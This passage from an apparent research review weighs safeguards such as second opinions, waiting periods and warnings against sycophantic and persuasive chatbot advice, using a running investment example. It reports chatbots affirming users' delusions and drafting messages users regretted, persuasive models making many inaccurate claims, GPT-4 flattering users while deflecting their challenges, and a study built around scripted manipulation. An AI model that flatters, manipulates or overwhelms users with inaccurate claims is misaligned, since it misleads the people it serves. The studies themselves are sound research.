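Much of the contradiction disappears once the comparisons are separated, because advice can be useful and still be less useful than it should be. The first two experiments found that agreeable advice was worse than less agreeable advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's data show the same pattern, since the gap was about 0.18 standard deviations wider with their more sycophantic chatbot than with their ordinary one. They also compared ordinary, somewhat sycophantic advice with no advice, and on average the advice was better.

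Differences between the tasks may explain some of the rest. A chatbot can help with a tax estimate because it has information about tax that doesn't depend on the answer the user hopes for. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account, and in the number game, the user saw only the evidence the chatbot selected. Ruth's decision has elements of both kinds of task. The chatbot may have a lot of information about why restaurants fail, but its only information about Colin comes from her. This explanation is plausible but not well supported. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, although none of their tasks involved a person's own friends or past behaviour.

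Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in any of these settings. People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident both when their accuracy improved and when almost all of them were wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one but apparently reduced errors less. Requiring a second opinion only for hesitant people would miss many of those who needed it.

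Conlon and Schwardmann also gave the same opening messages to 54 other models, and all of them were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic chatbot in the study. This is reassuring about models' default behaviour, but Ruth's requests for reasons in favour and for help with her doubts were much like the instruction that made that chatbot more sycophantic.

She also kept at it for three weeks, and there is less evidence about use that long than about brief use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI consistently made people feel good in the moment, but they did not become more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people became more inclined to take a chatbot's advice over repeated sessions, but the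 increase was very small (0.08 standard deviations). Neither result suggests that the average user quickly becomes dependent.

Together, the experiments weaken the case for reviewing every AI-advised decision. If ordinary AI advice improves decisions on average, a rule that applies only to people who consulted an AI may single out people who decide better than everyone else. The case for review is stronger when people use a chatbot to build up one side of an argument.

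### Persuasion, and how quickly it fades

When a chatbot is trying to change someone's mind, a waiting period can help only if the chatbot's influence fades before the wait ends.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers instructed 19 models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues and measured people's agreement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

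The most persuasive strategy was to present many facts. Models instructed to do this were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a percentage point. But claims became less accurate as models made more of them. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A reviewer given a long list of reasons by a persuasive AI should therefore expect many of them to be false, and will need time to find out which.

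Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. The difference seems to come from the number of checkable claims the AI made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

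This is a problem for advisory second opinions. If Ruth's accountant raises three good objections and the chatbot answers with 30 facts, the accountant may lose the argument despite being right. People in the experiments were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. But the debaters were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts, so Ruth's sister might do better than a champion debater.

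The same researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who had discussed political issues five to ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the decline is far too large to be just a result of how they analyzed the data.

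A further experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus, some of which they could donate to Save the Children. When people decided within minutes, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave. A delay before deciding would help most against persuasion that fades in this way, although the stakes in this experiment were tiny.

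Most cooling-off periods last days or weeks. Neither set of experiments measured opinions after two weeks, so we have to estimate the effect of a wait like Ruth's. If influence faded at a steady rate and 40% remained after a month, about 65% would remain after two weeks. The later results suggest that it fades fastest at the beginning, so the true figure is probably between 40% and 65%. A two-week wait would remove about half of the influence, and a three-day wait considerably less. Removing half could be enough for someone who was barely persuaded, but not for someone thoroughly convinced.

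The effect may fade less in a case like Ruth's. People hear opposing political views in the news and in conversation, but nobody will argue with Ruth about Colin's restaurant if she has told nobody about it. She can also return to the chatbot during the wait. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

Fading is also not always desirable. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which it talked people into them. A waiting period gives both kinds of persuasion time to fade, so some people who were right to change their minds will have changed them back by the time it ends.

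### What records of real conversations show

In experiments, researchers choose the topic, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what people ask AI for of their own accord. The study covers about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. The researchers used one AI model to filter out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and another to rate the rest.

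The ratings covered three ways a conversation might lead someone astray. The AI might encourage false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. The user might let it make moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Or the user might let it make personal decisions or write personal messages, then act on the result with little thought. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type.

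The first of these rates is close to the 10 in 10,000 assumed earlier, but it counts conversations rather than decisions. Ruth may have had 20 conversations about a single investment, and someone debugging a program may have had as many without making any serious decision. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and these had very little potential for distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and a little over 1% of those about business and finance. The rate among serious personal decisions could therefore be many times higher than the overall rate, but nobody has measured it.

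Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs of actual harm, as opposed to the potential for it. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who come to regret a decision often don't return to tell the chatbot. But classification errors could also make them too high, because classifiers, like human reviewers, produce many false alarms when looking for rare events. In a validation test, more than 95% of the AI ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so the AI could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones fairly often.

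The study covers one company's product, and users of other chatbots may behave differently. Small rates can still involve many people. With 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 would be about 76,000 conversations each day.

### Individual cases

Sharma and colleagues also describe about 100 cases in which users seem to have been harmed, summarizing them to protect privacy. In about half, users believed elaborate false stories, such as that intelligence services were watching them, and the chatbot had agreed. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most still believed the story when the conversation ended.

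In the other half, people had sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them on, usually to a partner, a former partner or a relative. Many regretted it immediately, and some of them wrote "It wasn't me" afterwards.

The two groups would need different safeguards. A delay might have prevented some of the messages, although people may have felt regret only once they saw the reply. For someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy, talking to an outsider seems more promising than waiting. But no institution reviews a person's text messages before they are sent, so a formal review requirement would reach almost none of these cases. Only the chatbot's provider or the user could add a pause.

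One of the gravest reported harms is a teenager's suicide. Cheng and colleagues cite news coverage of a 2025 lawsuit over the death and the use of ChatGPT. The claims in such a lawsuit are one side's allegations until a court has tested them. If the case reveals the conversations, people designing safeguards can learn what the chatbot wrote, how the exchange developed and whether another person could have stepped in at some point. Experiments can't ethically provide that evidence.

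Lawsuits and case summaries cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger, and without it some might have come to harm anyway or been helped. Cases also don't show how often such harm happens, because the ones that reach a court or a newspaper are the most serious, and people whom a chatbot talked out of a terrible decision rarely make the news. They are good evidence that a kind of harm deserves investigation, but a poor basis for estimating how much of it a rule would prevent.

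### Why people may not ask for a second opinion

The simplest safeguard would be to let users decide when to ask a friend for a second opinion, but this works only if they notice when they need one.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Ratings were more favourable than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, but less favourable than average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values or on a judgement that wasn't really theirs. People seem to like such conversations at the time but think less of them after acting.

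The second half of that finding is weaker than it sounds. The researchers compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time. They also used expressions of regret as one sign of a distorted action, and someone who writes that they regret following the chatbot's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

As an exception, people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave better ratings than average. These cases could be identified without the users expressing regret. The users appear not to have known that anything was wrong, so they would have had no reason to ask anyone for a second opinion before or after acting.

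Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the affirming chatbot more than the disapproving one, and often described it as objective or fair. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites Noshin and colleagues' finding that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. Some of the people most at risk may have nobody else to ask. About a quarter of the Claude.ai conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on the chatbot came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed.

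Most people are probably not in this position. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Those who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. For everyday decisions, users may need little protection. But a voluntary safeguard works best for people who already have doubts, and a chatbot that agrees with everything tends to remove those doubts.

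People can impose the requirement on themselves in advance. If Ruth had arranged a hold with her bank months ago, it would apply on Friday however sure she felt by then. An automatic prompt would not depend on her having doubts either, although it helps only if people take notice of it.

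## Experiments that add a second opinion or a delay to AI advice

No published trial seems to have tested whether decisions based on advice from a flattering or persuasive chatbot turn out better when people must first get a human second opinion, wait, or talk to someone. Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly with simpler AI systems and pauses of a few seconds.

Some recent experiments lacked only a group that consulted both an AI and a person. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots with no chatbot, but nobody in their experiment consulted a person. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant or with nobody. Neither conversation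 changed how much people gave. Because the AI did not affect donations and nobody talked to both advisers, the experiment cannot show whether a person can undo an AI's influence.

The closest thing to a direct trial is *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), which tested a program that monitors a person's conversation with a chatbot and warns of sycophancy and other manipulation, such as favouring a particular brand. An animated dog, which runs on a different model from the chatbot, gives the warnings. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups, and everyone planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them at certain points.

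People who got no warnings followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who were warned when the manipulation happened. People who also had to write a response to the warning followed them 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either other group. Teaching people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly help. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the written response or the teaching. It measured only how often people followed manipulative recommendations, so the warnings may also have put them off good ones.

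People rarely noticed the manipulation, even with warnings. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic replies and complied with 77%, and four in five never flagged any manipulation. The successful warnings changed what people did without making them report more manipulation. This is encouraging for automatic safeguards, which have to work on people who see no need for them. But the dog interrupted during the conversation, whereas Ruth's accountant would hear about the restaurant after she had been discussing it with the AI for three weeks.

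### Second opinions shown beside the AI's answer

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments on adding second opinions to AI advice, with 428, 516 and 336 participants. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with an AI's verdict on the screen. The AI, a small language model trained for the task, was right about 15 of the 20 reviews. Some participants also saw the verdict of a peer who had judged the same reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers. Depending on the group, the peers agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews.

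In the first experiment, people in three of the four groups saw a peer's verdict on every review. They followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Among people shown the peers who agreed with the AI most, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6.

The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a 12-point improvement on the quarter of reviews it got wrong adds 3 points to overall accuracy, and a 6-point loss on the rest takes away about 4.6. The actual change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. At these rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot might well do worse than that when judging its user's plans, though it would probably do better on ordinary factual questions.

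The agreement rates imply that the three sets of peers were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time, so one group of participants gave weight to advice that was worse than a coin toss. When a peer disagreed with the AI, people became less likely to follow the AI, by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used disagreement as a rough sign of how good the AI was, instead of judging who was right about the review in front of them. The peers gave no reasons, which would have made that judgment harder.

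Most participants probably didn't read the reviews properly either. Each review was nearly 300 words long, and the median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds. Reading every word would have required a speed of about 2,000 words a minute. Someone with $60,000 at stake would presumably be more careful, and an accountant would explain the objection. So the experiment is better evidence about hurried staff checking a queue of AI outputs than about Ruth.

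In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI, but this made no detectable difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, over-reliance fell in three of them, and accuracy fell in two. The "other AI" opinions really came from the same human peers, so the experiment doesn't show that a second AI is as useful as a second human. A real second model would be more likely than a person to repeat the first one's mistakes, given the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found.

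In the third experiment, people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one, and fewer than 40% ever did. Among everyone given the option, under-reliance still rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly. Results were better for the 31 people who asked at least once and whose peers usually agreed with the AI. They followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73% compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 people who asked and whose peers usually disagreed with the AI, under-reliance rose and accuracy did not change significantly.

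This is weak evidence for letting users choose whether to get a second opinion. People who ask for one may differ from those who don't in ways the matching missed. The 31 people were also only slightly better than chance at knowing when to ask. They asked for a second opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

A flattering chatbot might also make people less inclined to ask other people for advice. In the three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People generally preferred advice from friends and family to the AI's, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The effect was small and seems to have come mostly from people feeling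 understood by the AI, not from becoming more certain.

Nobody seems to have repeated Lu and colleagues' experiments with a current chatbot. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studies advice from several AIs at once, notes that most experiments still give people a single AI adviser.

### A second human who settles disagreements

Lu and colleagues' participants had to decide for themselves when the AI and the peer disagreed. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a second human decides instead. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets, which contained 41,809 choices by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

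The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points. But it needed a second human in roughly 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

However, the second human was much worse at stopping bad AI advice, which is the purpose of this safeguard, than people who received the advice directly after forming their own view. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first human, the second human rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received it directly.

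The tree performed better because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with someone. In 1,000 typical cases, the AI would be right and the first human wrong in about 210, and the reverse would be true in about 130.

| Type of disagreement | Cases | Right final answers with AI advice | Right final answers with a second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first human wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
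| AI wrong, first human right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

Per 1,000 decisions, the second human confirms 78 more of the AI's good answers and accepts 43 more of its bad ones. The net gain is 35 correct decisions, or 3.5 percentage points, which is fairly close to the pooled estimate. The tree improved accuracy by getting people to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

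People who received advice directly weren't especially good at recognising bad advice. They kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but also 66% of the time when it was right, so most of their success against bad advice came from a general tendency to keep their own answer. The second human had no earlier answer to defend, and sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. This fresh judgement was therefore less reliable when the AI was wrong, which is when it was most needed.

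At these rates, the tree is better than direct advice as long as the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In the ten datasets, it was right in about 62%. An AI that deliberately misled people on certain questions could easily fall below 47% on those questions, and the tree would then make things worse. But this comparison assumes that people would still reject 80% of the AI's wrong answers. In the datasets, the AI gave a verdict or a probability, sometimes with a level of confidence, rather than talking for three weeks with someone who already half agreed with it. If Ruth now rejects fewer than 47% of the AI's wrong answers, even this unimpressive second human would be an improvement.

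The second human's skill also matters. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without AI advice, Berger and colleagues divided these people into strong, average and weak judges. When the second human was strong, the tree beat AI advice by 17 percentage points for weak first judges and by 5.6 points for strong ones. When the second human was weak, the tree did worse than AI advice by 1 to 3.3 points. Requiring a second opinion without regard to the second person's skill could therefore reduce accuracy.

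The tree usually kept its advantage when the AI's answer was explained. It was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice and less accurate in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone identified correctly only 51% of the time.

In their companion paper, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with a majority vote of three humans in six datasets. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. People's judgements tend to resemble one another's more than they resemble a machine's, so adding two humans improves accuracy less than formulas that assume independent judges suggest. This weakens the case for having several people review every decision, but only where the AI has no information about what the user wants to hear.

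All these results come from reanalyses of classification tasks with known answers. The researchers took answers that people had given separately in earlier experiments and calculated what would have happened if one person had been the tiebreaker for another, so nobody actually reviewed a disputed case. A reviewer who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might look harder at the case, or might defer to the AI. Unlike a tiebreaker in these datasets, a reviewer could also ask questions or suggest a third option, such as putting $15,000 into the restaurant instead of $60,000.

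### Delays and forced pauses

The delays in these experiments lasted seconds. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. Some people saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, choose an answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

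Taken together, the three obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better with no suggestion. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

The combined result doesn't show how much the waiting contributed. The 30-second wait also came before the advice, which gave people a chance to think without it. Ruth's fortnight would come after the chatbot had given its advice and arguments, so the pause would have to help with reconsidering them.

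Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a pause after the advice. People answered 30 school science questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one group, people who rated their trust above 8 had to wait 10 seconds before their next final choice and were asked to consider the advice carefully. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy on those questions. Each group had about 30 people, and the request may have mattered as much as the wait.

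A delay that gave people nothing to think about was less useful. When trust was low, the researchers delayed the AI's answer by 10 seconds for some people and showed them a message that it was thinking. This did not improve their decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra time to deliberate also did not appear to explain why AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings.

Srinivasan and Thomason also found reasons to add friction selectively. Doctors in their experiments accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was high, showing people reasons the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing the reasons every time was less effective, and with an overconfident AI it left highly trusting people worse off than showing nothing. People may stop reading a warning that always appears,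 which is a problem for any rule that adds the same step to every decision.

Selecting the right moments is difficult, though. The participants reported their own trust after every question, which few chatbot users would do. When the researchers tried to infer trust from how people had used the AI, none of their methods detected high or low trust well. A chatbot provider has much more text to work with, but it rarely learns whether the chatbot's advice was right.

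Forcing people to think doesn't always help, either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of 373 people making psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence, in which three interventions meant to force thinking did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The pauses that worked seem to have done so mostly by getting inattentive people to pay attention. Ruth has paid close attention to her chatbot for three weeks, and 10 more seconds would not give its influence time to fade or bring her any new information. These experiments support adding a brief pause to routine work with AI, but they are very weak evidence for a waiting period of days or weeks.

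### Loan officers and bankers

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from lending, where lenders eventually learn whether a borrower repays. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Their joint decisions were better than those either made alone.

The researchers varied how much information evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people have better grounds for questioning an AI, but not whether urging them to do so helps. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* nevertheless presents it as showing that loan officers decide better when encouraged to question AI recommendations.

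Tian Lu, one of the researchers, told ASU News that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons seemed inconsistent. Seeing the rationale did not make them disagree much more often, but it helped them choose the right cases. The main benefit was that fewer qualified applicants were refused loans, with no significant increase in risky approvals.

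This is evidence against keeping a reviewer blind throughout. But the loan algorithm's rationale listed the factors behind its recommendation, whereas Ruth's chatbot wrote arguments for a plan at her request, and inconsistencies may be harder to find in persuasive prose. The experiment also did not test having evaluators record a blind verdict first.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied records from a small-business lender. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they had collected and used more "soft" information, which is hard to record in a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The study is not an experiment, but it suggests that a useful reviewer has different information and no stake in the deal.

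Experienced reviewers also don't necessarily make good AI advice worse. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with a large European savings bank that compared investment advice from an AI with advice that a human banker had also worked on. The results run against the common worry that people will override AI output inefficiently. However, bankers and loan officers do this work for a living, unlike most people a chatbot user might consult.

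### Checking an AI inside the conversation

Many people first think of checking AI advice by questioning the AI itself. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional clothing company and recommend one of its brands for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts, many of them attempts to test or challenge the model's suggestions.

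GPT-4 tended to respond by defending its original recommendation, at first with statistics and other supporting information. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them that it was being careful, but kept the same conclusion. With further challenges it argued more forcefully, using a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts to build rapport.

GPT-4 kept its answer while agreeing with the consultants in tone, and its replies even described their assessments as correct. This differs from the usual picture of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer as soon as the user objects. A consultant could easily have felt that the model had taken the objection seriously.

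Downes points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending the original recommendation may have been reasonable. A good human analyst would also produce more evidence when challenged. Walsh's account describes how the model's tactics can make a check fail, but not how often they led someone to accept a bad recommendation. It also doesn't compare the consultants with people who checked their answers elsewhere.

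Its practical lesson holds whether or not newer models defend their answers as persistently. Suppose Ruth tells her chatbot that the revenue forecast looks too high. A model that tends to defend its answers will keep the forecast and a sycophantic one will lower it, whether or not the forecast is sound, so the reply tells her very little about the forecast. She would learn more by asking Colin for the takings from his last restaurant, or by having an accountant make a separate forecast from the lease and the menu prices.

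The researchers likewise recommend checking facts outside the chat. They also suggest that organisations use separate AI "judges" to criticise the first model's output. That would be cheaper than human review, but a judge might share the first model's errors or defer to its answer. It would therefore be safer to have the judge answer the question before showing it the first model's answer.

An outside check also works less well if the user then takes the result back to the chatbot. If Ruth pastes the accountant's objections into the chat and asks what the chatbot thinks, she may, like the consultants, get a long, polite and well-organised rebuttal with nobody there to answer it. A consultation rule could give the accountant the last word, for example by requiring a short conversation on the day of the transfer so that Ruth can raise any rebuttals she has collected. No experiment has tested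 whether the order matters, but it would be easy to include in a trial.

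## Laboratory research on advice and group decisions

An accountant's objections can help Ruth only if she gives them some weight. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much weight people give to advice, mostly with factual questions and small payments for accuracy. These tasks are very different from deciding whether to invest in a friend's restaurant, but they have right answers, so researchers can check whether the advice made people more accurate.

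### How much weight people give to advice

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees someone else's answer and then answers again. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them another student's answer to each question, picked at random, and let them revise their own. They earned a bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. The usual measure of how far people move is

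weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 1 that they adopted it completely, and 0.5 that they split the difference.

Suppose a student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905, an adviser says 1830, and the student settles on 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two answers, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.27, the average in Yaniv's experiment. The canal opened in 1869, so she has cut her error from 36 years to 16. Averaging the two answers would have brought her within two years of the correct date.

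The advisers were about as accurate as the people they advised, so those people had no general reason to favour their own answers. Favouring one's own answer is common. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

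These averages hide a lot of variation. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the weights were about 0.3 or less and 22% were about 0.7 or more. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, likewise found that people often pick one of the two answers instead of averaging them. Picking works well if one judge is much better and the person can tell which, but otherwise averaging is safer.

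Yaniv argues that people give advice less weight than their own answer because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. In support of this, students who knew more history gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less. In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.17 to advice far from their own answer.

If this explanation is right, three weeks with a chatbot should make Ruth discount the accountant's advice more heavily, because she now has many reasons in favour of the restaurant, whether or not they are good ones. Yaniv's students had only their own memories to rely on, so his experiments don't test this prediction.

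However, even heavily discounted advice can change a decision. With the earlier figures of $60,000 lost on a bad investment and $15,000 earned on a good one, Ruth should invest only if she is at least 80% confident. Suppose she is 92% confident and the accountant puts the chance at 20%. If she gives the accountant's estimate a weight of 0.27, her confidence falls to about 73%, which is low enough to change her decision. At a weight of 0.17, it falls to just under 80%, so the decision could go either way.

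Discounting advice is sometimes reasonable. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants in these experiments also live in a world where trusting others too much can do them serious harm. Advisers in the laboratory are usually honest strangers with nothing to gain, whereas Colin's business partner wants money from Ruth.

Some evidence also comes from everyday dilemmas, which are closer to Ruth's situation than history questions are. Nautilus' *Can I Give You Some Advice* reports a cross-cultural study in which people tended to prefer their own thinking to a friend's advice, especially in societies that value independence. They expected other people to be as likely to take a friend's advice as to think alone. But the dilemmas were imaginary, and people may behave differently with a friend in front of them.

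### What one or two more opinions add

Advice reduced the average error of Yaniv's students by a fifth, from 56.2 years to 44.8, even though they gave it too little weight. If they had increased the weight by 0.17 on every question, the error would have fallen by only another 3% to 5%. Most of the benefit came from giving the advice some weight at all. In the second experiment, the less knowledgeable students' errors fell by 27% and the more knowledgeable students' by 6%.

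In a third experiment, Yaniv replaced the real advice with numbers that a computer produced by raising or lowering each student's first answer by a fixed amount. Half of this "advice" pointed away from the truth, and accuracy did not significantly improve. The earlier gains therefore seem to have come from information in the advice, not just from answering a second time.

The theoretical gain from averaging depends on how similar the judges' errors are. If *n* equally accurate judges have no shared bias and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the typical (root-mean-square) error of their average, as a fraction of one judge's, is

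√[(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n]

| Correlation between errors | Error reduction from one more opinion | Error reduction from two more opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 27% |
| 0.77 | 6% | 8% |

Spiro cites correlations of up to 0.3 between human forecasters and found an average correlation of 0.77 between AI models. At those correlations, asking two more people would reduce Ruth's error more than three times as much as asking two more models. In both cases, the second extra opinion would reduce her error less than the first.

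Yaniv's review *The Benefit of Additional Opinions* reaches a similar conclusion and reports that people tend to discount dissenters. If Ruth and Colin favour the restaurant and the chatbot agrees, they may discount the accountant's dissent.

Averaging requires numbers, so it suits a forecast of the restaurant's takings better than the decision whether to invest. Ruth could average the accountant's forecast with her own and then see whether the investment still made sense.

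### How discussion can spoil independent opinions

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing one another's answers affects people's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them questions such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average answer, everyone's answers or nothing. They never spoke to one another, and the researchers paid them only for accuracy.

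When students saw others' answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it. These students became more confident than those who did not see others' answers.

Lorenz and colleagues explain the effect with an identity:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

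Each term is a mean of squared distances. The first measures how far the group's average is from the truth, the second how far individuals are from the truth, and the third how far individuals are from the group's average.

Suppose the restaurant will attract 40 customers a night, and three friends separately predict 28, 40 and 64. Their average is 44. The average individual error is 240, the diversity is 224, and the error of the average is 16. The friends then compare notes and revise their predictions to 42, 44 and 46. The average is still 44 and its error is still 16, but diversity has fallen to about 3 and the average individual error to about 19.

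The friends are individually much more accurate after talking, but Ruth is worse off if she asks them only then. Before they talked, their answers ranged from 28 to 64, so she would have seen that nobody really knew. Afterwards, the three answers are almost identical, and the true answer is outside their range.

*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) seems to contradict Lorenz and colleagues. Participants made separate estimates, discussed the question online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, and then made second estimates. The second estimates were significantly more accurate than the first on 75% of the questions. People who answered twice on their own did not improve on any question. That result is slightly discouraging for waiting periods, though answering again in a laboratory is very different from thinking for two weeks.

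The participants in this experiment could exchange reasons, whereas the Zurich students saw only numbers. Gürçay and colleagues also measured a different outcome, individual accuracy. By the identity, this must have improved in Zurich too, because diversity fell sharply while the error of the average hardly changed. Discussion can therefore help participants while making their opinions less useful to someone comparing them.

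In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people. They found that whether social influence helped or harmed a group depended on how the first estimates were distributed and how far influence was concentrated in a few people. The datasets did not involve a chatbot, but one that everyone in a group consults would concentrate influence a great deal.

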